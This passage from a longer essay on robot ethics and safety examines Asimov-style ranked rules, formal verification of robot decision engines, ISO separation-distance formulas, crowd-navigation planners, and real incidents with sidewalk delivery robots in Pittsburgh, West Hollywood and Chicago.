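These are good demonstrations that a machine can follow the ranking, but weaker evidence about rescue. The protector was the faster robot and knew where the danger was, and the stand-in always walked in a straight line and stopped when something got in its way.

### Conflict inside one law

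The humanoid also dithered when two stand-ins walked towards danger at once. In three of the five trials described in Winfield's *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018), it set off towards one and then switched to the other. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive", which he says was partly because it re-evaluated everything about once a second. The code was identical to that of the earlier experiments, so the 0.2 margin was presumably in place and did not prevent the switching.

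A defender of ranked rules can fairly say that this is a fault of the implementation. In their 2015 presentation, Winfield and colleagues blamed the indecision on the robot having no lasting memory of its decisions, but they called the obvious remedy of remembering the first decision and sticking to it "just as bad". That seems too harsh. Although a robot that never reconsidered would do badly if the person it chose first turned away from the hole by herself, one that kept to its choice only until the rescue had succeeded or become impossible would avoid this problem. It should also have saved somebody in most of the 14 runs where the e-puck saved nobody. Asimov had thought of a remedy too. A reader of Winfield's blog quoted a passage from the novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which modern robots, faced with two exactly equal harms, choose at random and do not hesitate again.

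Random choice avoids the delay, and it is defensible when the two people are in the same position, but usually they are not. One may be a child, nearer to the hole or easier to reach, and the First Law does not specify whether these differences matter. Ranking the First Law above the other two does not help, because both rescues fall under it. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues conceded in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that Asimov's laws have no mechanism for such conflicts.

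Programmers therefore add one, sometimes without drawing much attention to it. The 2015 program adds up the outcomes for all the humans involved and keeps the actions with the lowest total. It scores a collision as 4 and a fall as 10, so it would cause two collisions (a total of 8) to prevent one fall, but not three (a total of 12). Many people would accept some number of minor injuries to prevent a serious one, but here that number depends entirely on the scores of 4 and 10, not on the order of the laws.

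*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives the example of an automated car crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus swerves back but will probably end in a severe collision. Each option is likely to injure someone, and the First Law forbids them all without ranking them. To choose, the car has to weigh the severity of each possible crash against its probability and decide how much its own passengers count against the people in the bus.

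### The car that may not leave its driveway

Goodall also describes a conflict in everyday driving. A driverless car that followed the First Law literally might not shift into gear, because leaving the driveway and entering traffic carries some risk of injuring a human. It also could not brake sharply to avoid a collision, because braking can cause whiplash.

This follows from the formula for lexicographic choice. Suppose the trip has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone and staying at home has none. Then *h*₁ is 0.000001 for leaving and 0 for staying, so the car stays at home without reaching the Second Law, which covers the owner's order to drive to work. The inaction clause makes this worse, since the car must also consider harm that other drivers might do to its passengers. Any robot that compares exact estimates of risk has the same problem. Two estimates are almost never equal,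 so the First Law settles nearly every choice, however small the difference, and the lower laws have almost no effect.

Although Asimov's law forbids harm and does not mention risk, a robot that acts on predictions has to decide how probable an injury must be before it counts, because it cannot wait to find out whether the injury happens. The better answer is to treat small risks as ties, as the e-puck's designers did with three coarse scores and the humanoid's designers did with the threshold of 0.75. A car that counted anything below some level of risk as safe would leave the driveway, and speed limits already reflect a similar decision for human drivers. However, the car would no longer be following Asimov's law, but a law that forbids risk above a level people would have to choose.

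Any threshold for ignoring small risks would also have to be chosen carefully. If a car treats two actions as equally safe whenever their risks differ by less than a set margin, its preferences can be circular. Suppose the margin is one in a million and the car has three routes, with risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in a million. The safest route departs furthest from the owner's instructions, and the riskiest follows them exactly. The car prefers the middle route to the safest because their risks count as equal and the middle route follows the instructions more closely. It prefers the riskiest to the middle one for the same reason. But it prefers the safest to the riskiest because those two risks differ by more than the margin, so it has no best route. A fixed level avoids this circularity by treating every risk below it as zero, but creates a sharp jump at the boundary.

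Goodall doubts that adding or clarifying rules would ever produce a complete list, because vehicles will keep meeting new road designs and freak accidents, and somebody would need absolute moral authority to decide what is right in each. Traffic law is also incomplete, and drivers still find it very useful, but they supply the common sense that Goodall says any system of only three rules requires.

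### What a proof can establish

Ranked rules still have the advantage that people can read and check them. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* points out that a small typing error in the humanoid's code could completely reverse its priorities. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish whether a system meets its specification, can catch that kind of error.

Dennis and colleagues used model checking to prove results about the consequence engine that no number of trials with e-pucks could establish. In model checking, a program works through every possible run of a system and tests whether a logical statement holds in all of them. They rebuilt the engine as a ranked filter and tested it apart from any particular surroundings. It had to choose among four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes. The human or the robot could fall into a hole, and the human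 or the robot could collide with something. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. In every case, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted the same for every other action. A similar proof showed that it would select an action that put the robot in the hole only when each alternative did the same or was bad for the human.

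The same team also checked the engine in a simplified world, a grid of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the middle, a robot and two humans. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a human never fell in if the robot believed that human was in danger and had a safe path to them. Even so, one human fell in with a probability of about 72%, while the other never did.

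Both results are correct. Before anyone was in danger, the robot moved to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. The hole then lay between it and the second human whenever she needed help, so it had no safe path to her and the proof did not apply. The engine looked only one action ahead, so it could not predict that a harmless move would leave it unable to help later. Her chances therefore depended largely on where the robot's errand took it, although the errand ranked below her safety. Dennis and colleagues knew that their grid was crude, and looking further ahead might have saved her. But the proof concerned the engine's choices given its predictions, and people could easily mistake it for a proof that she would be safe.

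Bremner and colleagues applied the approach to physical robots. They dropped the humanoid's single score because people found it hard to understand and because arbitrary numbers can give a model checker endless cases to search. Their robot compared possible tasks using if-then-else statements in the order of Asimov's laws, and it logged its decisions for people to inspect afterwards. They added two tie-breakers below the Third Law. If the human was far from danger, the robot prioritised reaching the interception point early, in case its predictions were wrong. If the human was close to danger, it prioritised a shorter walk, because a walking robot may fall over.

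The comparison also had to be free of circles like the one in the driveway example, because the software selects nothing when no option is best. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues gave informal proofs that the comparison had no circles. The proofs assumed, for instance, that if one position is closer to a danger than a second, and the second is closer than a third, then the first is closer than the third. They claimed only that verification can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, given its beliefs, since nobody can prove that it will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world.

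In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) note that a proof might address either whether a program follows its rules correctly or whether the rules are the right ones. For the robot that used Asimov's laws, they could show that it broke the Third Law only when every other available task broke the First or the Second. To test whether rules are the right ones, they use scenarios where people already agree on the answer. One scenario involved an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing, and whose rules ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to itself, and damage to property. They checked every combination of four possible landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on an empty public road only if no empty field was available.

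*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* objects that such checks assume a single foreseen context and only one applicable plan. It is right about context, because the model checker covered only the kinds of landing site that its users had listed, but it seems mistaken about plans, since the aircraft had up to four to choose from.

Dennis and Fisher's best example is a smart home they programmed that failed to respond properly to a fire. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions that have both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The designers gave the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and gave people being safe a value of 10. When a fire broke out after dark, the house should have switched on the lights and told everyone to leave. It did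 not attempt an evacuation, because the lights were a bad consequence and people needed them to find their way out. The total value was +9, but the condition about means worked as a veto, much as the First Law does.

A proof that the house followed its rules would have succeeded without revealing the problem. Dennis and Fisher think many people asked to approve the rules would also have missed it, so they reject the idea that approval by the people affected is enough. A scenario test that required the house to evacuate in every fire, by day or night, would have exposed the problem. Repairing the rules was harder, and the designers could not at first agree how. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later effect of the lights rather than as a means to the escape.

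Verification therefore answers the objection that nobody can know what a robot with ranked rules will choose. Given the robot's predictions, engineers can know its choice with more certainty than they have about most software, and a hospital could reasonably insist on that. But someone must still decide which of two people the robot should save, or how much risk a car may take when it leaves the driveway, and write the answer into the rules. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a future system might learn its users' priorities and then re-check itself against standard scenarios, alerting people if those priorities produced an unacceptable result. Each scenario would be a fixed rule that forbids one result, such as leaving people in a burning house, whatever priorities the system had learned.

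## Keeping a safe distance, in a work cell and in a crowd

Factories already use a fixed rule that avoids most of these difficulties. Under this method, which engineers call speed and separation monitoring, a moving robot arm must stop before the distance between it and any person falls below a set minimum. The rule serves the same purpose as the old fence and requires no definition of harm or ranking of duties.

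### The protective separation distance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the rule in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains, the protective separation distance is the shortest one allowed between any hazardous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula:

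*Sp* = *Sh* + *Sr* + *Ss* + *C* + *Zd* + *Zr*

- *Sh* is how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and brakes. Unless sensors measure the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres a second, straight towards the robot.
- *Sr* is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- *Ss* is how far it travels while braking.
- *C*, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
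- *Zd* and *Zr* allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example for the UR10e, an arm designed to work near people. The arm moves at 5 metres a second, takes 4 milliseconds to react, and needs another 100 milliseconds to stop. In those 104 milliseconds, a person moving at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.6 × 0.104 = 0.166 metres. The arm covers 5 × 0.004 = 0.020 metres before it brakes and 0.050 metres while braking. These distances total 0.236 metres, and an engineer must then add *C* and *Zd* for the sensor in use. The error in the robot's own position is a twentieth of a millimetre, too small to matter.

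That result is probably too low. An arm that slowed evenly from 5 metres a second to rest in 100 milliseconds would travel 250 millimetres, not 50, and the safe distance would be 0.436 metres. The formula's accuracy depends on the stopping figures, so an installer should measure them on the actual arm with the load it will carry.

A slower robot does not always need less room. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a safe distance of about 0.8 metres for a smaller arm, the UR3, moving at half a metre a second. A person walks more than three times as fast as that, so most of the distance comes from the person's movement and the allowances for the sensors.

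Robots usually slow down before they have to stop. In the cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, a laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. If *d* is the distance to the nearest person, *d*₀ the edge of the protective field and *d*₁ the edge of the warning field, the arm runs at this fraction of its normal speed:

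*s*(*d*) = (*d* − *d*₀) / (*d*₁ − *d*₀)

The fraction is 0 inside the protective field and 1 beyond the warning field. If the fields end at 0.8 and 2 metres, for example, the arm would move at half speed when a worker is 1.4 metres away.

This rule works for reasons that don't apply to Asimov's laws. The scanner only has to detect that something is there. It doesn't have to identify a person or work out what she intends, because the formula already assumes that she is walking straight at the robot. The robot can almost always stop, and the factory loses only a little time when it does. Engineers can measure every term in the formula in advance. The rule can still fail, for instance if somebody runs, but it is then clear exactly which assumption was wrong.

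In February 2025, ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications, which now has a mandatory annex on separation distance (ISO, 2025). ISO deliberately avoids the term "collaborative robot" in the standard because engineers can verify only a particular application as safe for collaboration, not the arm itself, which might carry a hot metal bolt or a box of tissues. The standard is also written for workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people allowed in are working adults.

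### Why a robot freezes in a crowd

A robot that researchers tested at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) would hardly ever be free to move in a busy dining hall if it followed the factory rule. It needed half a second to stop from its top speed of about 0.3 metres a second. In that time a person could walk 0.8 metres towards it, and the robot would roll about 0.08 metres further. Its protective distance would therefore be nearly 0.9 metres, before any allowance for reaction time or sensors. At a density of 0.55 people per square metre, a circle of that radius around the robot contains more than one person on average. Slowing the robot down further would barely help, since nearly all of the distance comes from the person's walking.

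A robot with a planner can do better than this, because it can predict where people will be and look for a path between them. But planners run into a related difficulty, which Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described as the "freezing robot" problem. It develops in four steps:

1. The robot measures each person's position and velocity and projects them forward.
2. The uncertainty grows with time. If the robot knows a walker's velocity to within 0.3 metres a second, it can place her to within 0.3 metres one second ahead, but only to within 1.2 metres four seconds ahead.
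3. Each person therefore becomes a widening region of places where she might be. In a dense crowd these regions merge, until every path to the robot's goal crosses at least one.
4. The planner finds no path with an acceptable risk of collision, so the robot stops or makes a detour that has little to do with where people are actually going.

Taking a detour to avoid people can be worse than stopping. Trautman's thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), shows a run in which the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

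Since the trouble seems to start with uncertainty, many researchers tried to predict individuals more accurately. This helps in sparse crowds. Trautman argues that it cannot help in dense ones, and he makes the case by supposing that the robot knows everyone's path exactly. Let *r* be the robot's path and *z*₁ to *z*ₙ the known paths of *n* people. The planner looks for the *r* that minimises

*c*(*r*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ),

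which is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for colliding with anyone. Each extra person can add penalties but never remove any, so the lowest achievable cost rises as the floor fills up. Real predictions are less certain than this, which makes the cost higher still. The crowd need not even be large. If a few friends walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it has to go all the way round them, although they would gladly have let it through.

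The argument treats each path as if it blocked the floor permanently, though a person occupies any spot only briefly. A robot could wait for a gap, but a frozen robot is already doing that. The argument's more important assumption is that the known paths stay the same whatever the robot does. The friends would part for a robot much as they part for a pedestrian, so where they walk depends partly on where it goes. A forecast that accounted for this would have to predict their movements together with the robot's. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also concludes that a robot needs a model of how it and nearby people jointly avoid each other.

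A designer could simply assume that everybody will give way to the robot. Trautman rejects this because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and estimates everyone's paths together. His model starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of any combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

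1 − *α* exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the width of the safety margin, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. With *α* at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.40 when they are *h* apart and nearly 1 when they are far apart. Combinations of paths that bring two people, or a person and the robot, close together are therefore very improbable. In the most likely combinations, both move aside a little. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most likely combination, observes what people do, and recalculates. If someone keeps walking towards the robot, the observations eventually outweigh the expectation that she will make room, and the robot goes round her.

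### The dining-hall experiment

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this model in the Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a wheeled robot tried to cross six metres of floor among five to thirty diners. Three overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner received the five tracks most likely to lead to a collision. The diners hardly noticed the original robot, so the team built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

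A test operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted such runs as unsafe.

| What the planner modelled | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately, with likely destinations | 126 | 63% |
| Mutual adjustment, without likely destinations | 89 | 28% |
| Mutual adjustment, with likely destinations | 108 | 19% |

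The middle row is the best evidence for Trautman's argument. That planner modelled individuals more crudely than the one in the first row, yet its runs were unsafe less than half as often. The planner that treated people separately found few safe paths through the crowd, so it crept along the edges of the test area, where the robot's steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions.

The team also tested a much simpler planner, which resembled the factory rule. It steered the robot straight towards the goal and recalculated its speed about ten times a second. Each time, it predicted where people would be half a second later, discarded every speed that carried too high a risk of collision, and chose the fastest that remained. None of its runs was unsafe, but when the density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre, the robot stopped moving forward until enough diners had left.

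These figures need some caution because the operator walked within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the diners, and because deciding whether anyone was "making progress" took judgement. Trautman and colleagues also claim that their best planner performed comparably with human remote operators at densities near one person per square metre. At most densities it crossed the room nearly as quickly as the human operators, but all five of its runs in the densest conditions were unsafe, so their own counts do not support the claim for safety.

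### Robots that expect people to adjust

Later planners have made freezing rarer. *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away from areas where it would probably freeze, but acknowledges that it cannot prevent freezing altogether unless people cooperate. Probst, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Easy Way Through*, use two planners. One assumes that people will generally cooperate and heads for gaps in the crowd, while the other handles the next encounter. The method makes paths slightly longer and runs in real time on a mobile robot built by Honda. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) estimates how cooperative each pedestrian is and adjusts how far ahead the robot plans. It reports more successful runs and fewer collisions than competing methods.

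Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *HiCrowd* that a robot can also follow people who are already going its way. Their software sorts nearby pedestrians into groups by position, heading and speed. In training, the robot received rewards for reaching its goal and for matching the motion of the group that suited it best, and so learned to choose a point to follow. A second program steers the robot towards that point, with a penalty that rises steeply as the predicted distance to anyone shrinks.

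Zhu and colleagues tested the method with simulated pedestrians who reacted to the robot and with recorded ones who could not, so that in the recorded tests the robot depended on gaps people had already opened for themselves. They report less freezing than with earlier planners, and they also ran the robot without retraining in a public museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka. The method should suit places where people move in streams. It would probably have helped less at Caltech, where Trautman rarely saw such streams because diners were crossing in all directions between the pizza, the drinks and the buffet.

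These planners are hard to compare. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlling crowd density or testing at densities beyond those the developers had worked with.

There is also evidence that people adjust less than designers expect. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) analysed trials with 80 participants, half at the University of Michigan and half at a laboratory in Toulouse. Two people at a time built towers of blocks at tables around a square workspace 3.5 metres across, while a robot drove between the same tables. Each pair encountered five versions of the robot. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, and one assumed they would keep their current velocity. The other two allowed for cooperation, one using a model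 trained on recordings of pedestrians and the other using a planner that assumed people and the robot would share the work of avoiding each other.

More accurate predictions did not make the teams more productive. When the robot's output was averaged with the person's, both cooperative versions did worse than the robot that ignored people, although participants felt more comfortable around the trained model than around that robot. This is partly because accuracy is usually measured as the average distance between predicted and actual positions, and two predictions with the same average error can have very different consequences. If one underestimates a person's speed, the robot may try to pass in front of her and block her way.

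Stratton and colleagues also measured how far robots and people changed course to avoid a collision. A positive score means moving out of the way, and a negative one means heading more directly into a collision. In Michigan the robot averaged 0.03 and the people −0.04. In Toulouse the robot averaged 0.18 and the people 0.02. The Toulouse robot weighed 227 kilograms and the Michigan one less than 25, so people may have found the smaller robot easier to ignore, as the diners at Caltech did with their robot before it was given a hat. The sites also differed in other ways, and the researchers could not isolate the effect of size.

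These results do not refute Trautman, because two people in about 12 square metres are not a dense crowd, and his model, unlike the planner that did badly in Michigan, does not require people to do an equal share of the avoiding. They suggest that a designer should measure how much people yield to a particular robot in a particular place. How much people yield may also depend on whether they accept that the robot has any right of way. Thomas (2019), in *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, found such a link at doorways, but a more self-assured version of his robot sharply divided the participants.

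### What a limit leaves open

The planners in these experiments worked within fixed limits, and these findings are no reason to abandon such limits. Stratton and colleagues capped their robots at 0.3 metres a second, which they had found to be safe in that room. When a collision was imminent at Caltech, the cooperative planner cut the robot's forward speed to zero but let it keep turning to look for a way through. One diner kept stepping round to stay in front of it as it turned. Trautman and colleagues thought diners would understand this turning more easily than a complete halt, which might mean that the robot was waiting or that somebody had switched it off.

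Limits on force can also suit a crowd better than limits on distance. As an alternative to keeping a robot away from people, ISO 10218-2 covers power and force limiting, which restricts how hard the robot may strike or press against a person. A light, slow linen trolley that met such a limit could travel through a hospital entrance where it would have to stand still under the separation formula.

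But the standard does not cover that entrance. The scope statement of ISO (2025) excludes medical and healthcare uses, household products, and service robots to which the public can have access. It also excludes the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform or a driverless truck. On that wording, a humanoid's walking would fall outside the standard even in a warehouse closed to visitors, and other standards would have to cover it. The separation formula also rests on the assumption that stopping makes a robot safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power can fall over, so a safe distance would have to include the space it might fall into.

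Even a suitable limit would only rule out some of a robot's possible movements. In the tower-building study, people walked faster when the robot took longer routes, and in Toulouse they were less comfortable when it moved faster and more directly. The speed cap was the same throughout and did not determine whether the robot or the person carrying the blocks should wait.

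## Unwritten norms on pavements, in lifts and in homes

People who share a workspace or a pavement usually rely on unwritten norms to decide who should wait. They notice who is carrying something, who is in a hurry, who works there and who would find it hard to step aside. Critics of fixed rules therefore object that a robot can follow every safety rule and still behave wrongly, because the right behaviour depends on the place, people's roles, the urgency of the errand and the local culture.

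### A robot at the lift

In *What should a robot do?* (Robohub, 2014), AJung Moon, then a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, describes a large robot that has to deliver a package upstairs. Someone is already waiting for the lift or riding in it, and there may not be room for both.

Moon belonged to the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that wanted users, industry and policymakers to help decide how robots behave. Its members varied three things about the encounter. The robot's mail was urgent or ordinary, the person was inside the lift or waiting for it, and the person was empty-handed, carrying heavy things or in a wheelchair. That makes twelve scenarios. In an online survey, eight people ranked four possible behaviours in each:

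- The robot lets the person go ahead and says it will take the next lift.
- It stands by the lift and does nothing.
- It says that it has urgent mail, asks the person to get out, and takes the lift.
- It says that it is on an urgent errand and asks whether the person is in a hurry.

When the mail was urgent, respondents preferred the robot to ask, whoever the person was and wherever they stood, and they thought doing nothing was the worst choice. When the mail was ordinary, they wanted the robot to give way and disliked a refusal most. A robot that stands silently beside a lift stays within any sensible limit on speed, distance or force, but people can't tell whether it is going to get in.

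The team then trained a program on the rankings. The program tried behaviours in each scenario and received the largest reward for the one respondents liked best and the largest penalty for the one they liked least, until it chose the favourite every time. A PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage, then identified which scenario it was in and used the behaviour the program had learned for it.

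Moon concludes that ethical behaviour depends on context and communication, so it is not simply a set of inflexible rules. The survey supports only part of this. Neither the wheelchair nor the person's position changed which action was most popular, so a fixed rule to ask if the mail is urgent and otherwise give way would reproduce the robot's behaviour. That rule would probably be a good one for an office. However, eight respondents are too few to establish that a wheelchair makes no difference, and Moon expects that a wheelchair user who cannot take the stairs may see no reason to leave the lift for a robot.

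Her point about communication is stronger. A robot that asks can learn things it cannot see, such as that a person is late for an appointment. But somebody still has to decide what the robot should do when the person says they are in a hurry too, and who in the office may mark a package "urgent".

### What looks out of place

The lift survey could only show the importance of details its designers had thought of. Yu, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Out of Place Robot in the Wild*, used a more open method. They asked people to hold up a pocket-sized photo frame containing a picture of a cube-shaped robot wherever a robot would seem disruptive, and take a photograph. They collected 27 entries, some from their research group in Sydney and the rest from a workshop in New Zealand. Eight of the eleven workshop participants walked around central Wellington, and the other three explored streets online.

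One entry showed people standing outside a coffee shop. A robot collecting an order would need to find out whether they were queuing or just talking. Another came from a rainy street where everyone had moved under the awnings, so a small robot there could trip somebody. At a crossing, a participant who had the right of way waved on a driver who had already waited a long time for other pedestrians. A robot that always used its right of way would be within the law, but the participant thought people might find it "inconsiderate".

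These are good examples of what a rule-writer could miss. They are not evidence of how often robots cause such trouble, because the participants were researchers, became co-authors of the paper, and were looking for problems with imaginary robots. In the crossing example, a predictable robot could be better even if it seems a little rude. A pedestrian can catch a driver's eye before giving up her turn, but a robot that sometimes yields and sometimes doesn't may confuse the driver.

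Yu and colleagues also cite a real case from September 2022, when a delivery robot entered a crime scene in Los Angeles and, they write, ignored the police tape. According to IoT World Today's *Video Shows Self-Driving Delivery Robot Invading Crime Scene* (2022), however, the robot, which belonged to Serve Robotics, waited at the tape until a bystander lifted it. It apparently followed a rule against driving into obstacles, and the tape was no longer in its way. A person would have known that police tape still forbids entry when somebody lifts it.

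At home, the norms are often about what a robot may see, record or repeat. A robot could stay a metre away from everyone and still intrude by following a guest into the bedroom. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed 43 papers on social robots in health care, education and private homes, then asked two focus groups of experts in technology ethics to check the values they had found. Many of the concerns come in opposing pairs. A robot can keep a lonely person company, but that person may become emotionally dependent on it. It can help people meet, but it can also replace visits between them. If it does not adapt to its users, some may feel excluded, but adapting usually requires it to collect information about them and about guests who never agreed to this.

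The review catalogues researchers' concerns, which may differ from what householders want. It classifies 24 of the papers under health care and only one under the home. All the papers came from institutions in North America and Western Europe, so they are a poor guide to household customs elsewhere.

### The kerb ramp in Pittsburgh

On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street. A Starship Technologies delivery robot was standing on the far kerb ramp, the short slope she needed to get from the road to the pavement. In an essay excerpted by the disability-journalism centre NCDJ, Ackerman writes that the robot had not crossed with the pedestrians and did not move as the walk signal ended. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. In a passage that Girma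 (2020) quotes, she writes that she got off the road by climbing the kerb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway up.

The robot hit nobody. It was apparently following a rule to wait until it sensed a safe time to cross, according to a tweet by Ackerman that the trade publication Food On Demand reproduces. Waiting is a sensible precaution against traffic, but the robot waited where doing so endangered somebody else.

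The university paused the tests within two hours. Starship said its robots are meant to wait behind the ramp, but an error in the map of that junction had put this one in the wrong place (The Pitt News, *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*, 2019). The company corrected the map and began reviewing other junctions. It also told The Spoon that its footage showed Ackerman was able to reach the pavement (*Starship's Robots Pulled from University of Pittsburgh After Accessibility Incident*). This is consistent with her account, since she reached it by going over the kerb. Tests resumed after Starship changed its software, and the service opened the following January, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

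The case is weaker evidence against fixed rules than it first appears, because Starship already had a suitable rule about ramps, which the robot broke because of bad data. But the problem probably extended beyond one junction. *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard* (Martines, 2019) reports that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, had been stuck behind a Starship robot on a ramp for three changes of the lights. The city had worried about wheelchair users, and had made Starship meet with an accessibility programme before it issued the permits. Ackerman doubted that the robots could wait anywhere near a crossing without getting in someone's way.

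A robot that stands still can be a nuisance away from ramps too. Girma was walking with a guide dog when she met a delivery robot. She hoped it would detect her and roll away, but it stayed where it was. If it was following the usual rule of stopping near people, the rule had made it an obstacle she had to find her way around.

### Giving way in West Hollywood

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter along a pavement in West Hollywood when a Serve robot repeatedly moved into his path. He accelerated to get round it, the robot stopped, and he ran into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) quotes Serve's explanation that a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give them the right of way had instead impeded him, and that the robot had then sensed a person very close by and come to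 a full stop, its "fail-safe state". ABC7's *Delivery robot hits man on mobility scooter in West Hollywood* (2025) reports that Chaney told a media company the robot also backed into him, whereas Serve's account ends with the robot standing still.

By Serve's account, the robot was following two reasonable rules, to yield and to stop when someone is near. Two pedestrians who step to the same side usually sort it out with a glance, but Chaney could not tell what the robot was trying to do, and he thought its movements looked intentional. A scooter also cannot sidestep. A robot that pulled over early and waited would probably have been better for him, though in a crowd that policy brings back the freezing robot problem. Serve promised to improve its robots' navigation but did not say what it would change.

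### Broken glass and a crowd of robots in Chicago

Some failures on pavements have little to do with social norms. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that on 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a bus shelter in Chicago, and that two days later a robot from another company, Coco Robotics, broke a second shelter. Nobody was hurt. The Coco robot's top speed was about 5 miles an hour, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. Both companies opened investigations and promised to pay for the glass, but in their initial statements neither gave a cause or announced a change to its robots. It is hard to tell which rule either robot was following, but a rule against hitting objects would have covered either case if the robot had registered the glass.

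ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a group of Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement on 31 August. The company blamed a deployment error that made several of them change route simultaneously as they left their station. Each robot may have been following its own route correctly, but rules about how one robot treats one pedestrian do not cover how much of a pavement a fleet may occupy. Coco apologised, and ABC7 mentions no further change.

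The companies say such events are rare. Coco said its shelter crash was the first collision of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* prints a statement in which Serve claims hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident. That claim apparently leaves out Chaney's collision, after which he said his scooter malfunctioned. Collision counts also leave out blocked ramps and pavements, which are much of what people complain about. A Chicago petition against the robots had over 3,700 signatures, and its organiser said he had received reports of hundreds of incidents, but he was collecting them from people who already objected to the robots.

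Courts may eventually produce better evidence. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a woman sued a delivery-robot company in July 2026, alleging that a robot repeatedly struck and injured her.

### Whose norms should a robot copy?

Where written rules fall short, a robot might instead learn what people around it consider appropriate. Lena Fiedler, a philosopher at the Technical University of Berlin, argues in *What's appropriate?!* that this could make the robot unjust. She rejects two approaches. In the first, designers give the robot one set of norms for everybody, such as speaking German and addressing people formally, which suits some groups and excludes others. In the second, the robot adapts to each person, so it might speak German to an elderly woman and English to a person of colour because it assumes that he is foreign. She thinks many widely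 accepted norms are oppressive, so a robot should not follow a norm merely because most people do.

The reaction to Chaney's video gives her argument some support. Under a television station's post about the collision, a comment siding with the robot received more than 2,900 likes, and other commenters accused Chaney of staging it. On his own TikTok account, most commenters sympathised with him. A robot trained on public approval would learn from the first audience that the man on the scooter was in the wrong, and would learn the opposite from the second.

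Fiedler prefers to start from values. One framework she recommends, by Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow, names six: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. Another, *Robots for Social Justice*, evaluates a robot by whether it enlarges what people are able to do and be, an idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Fiedler admits that both remain largely conceptual, and her own application of the first shows why engineers would find it difficult. She wants robots to help individuals with their particular needs without collecting or analysing personal data to change how they treat someone, but a robot has to notice something about a person to give her extra time at a door.

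Asking people what they need, as the robot did at the lift, would reduce that conflict. However, German rules for autonomous robots in traffic allow sound signals only as warnings, so a robot needs a special permit to speak and, as Fiedler points out, may not even say hello without one.

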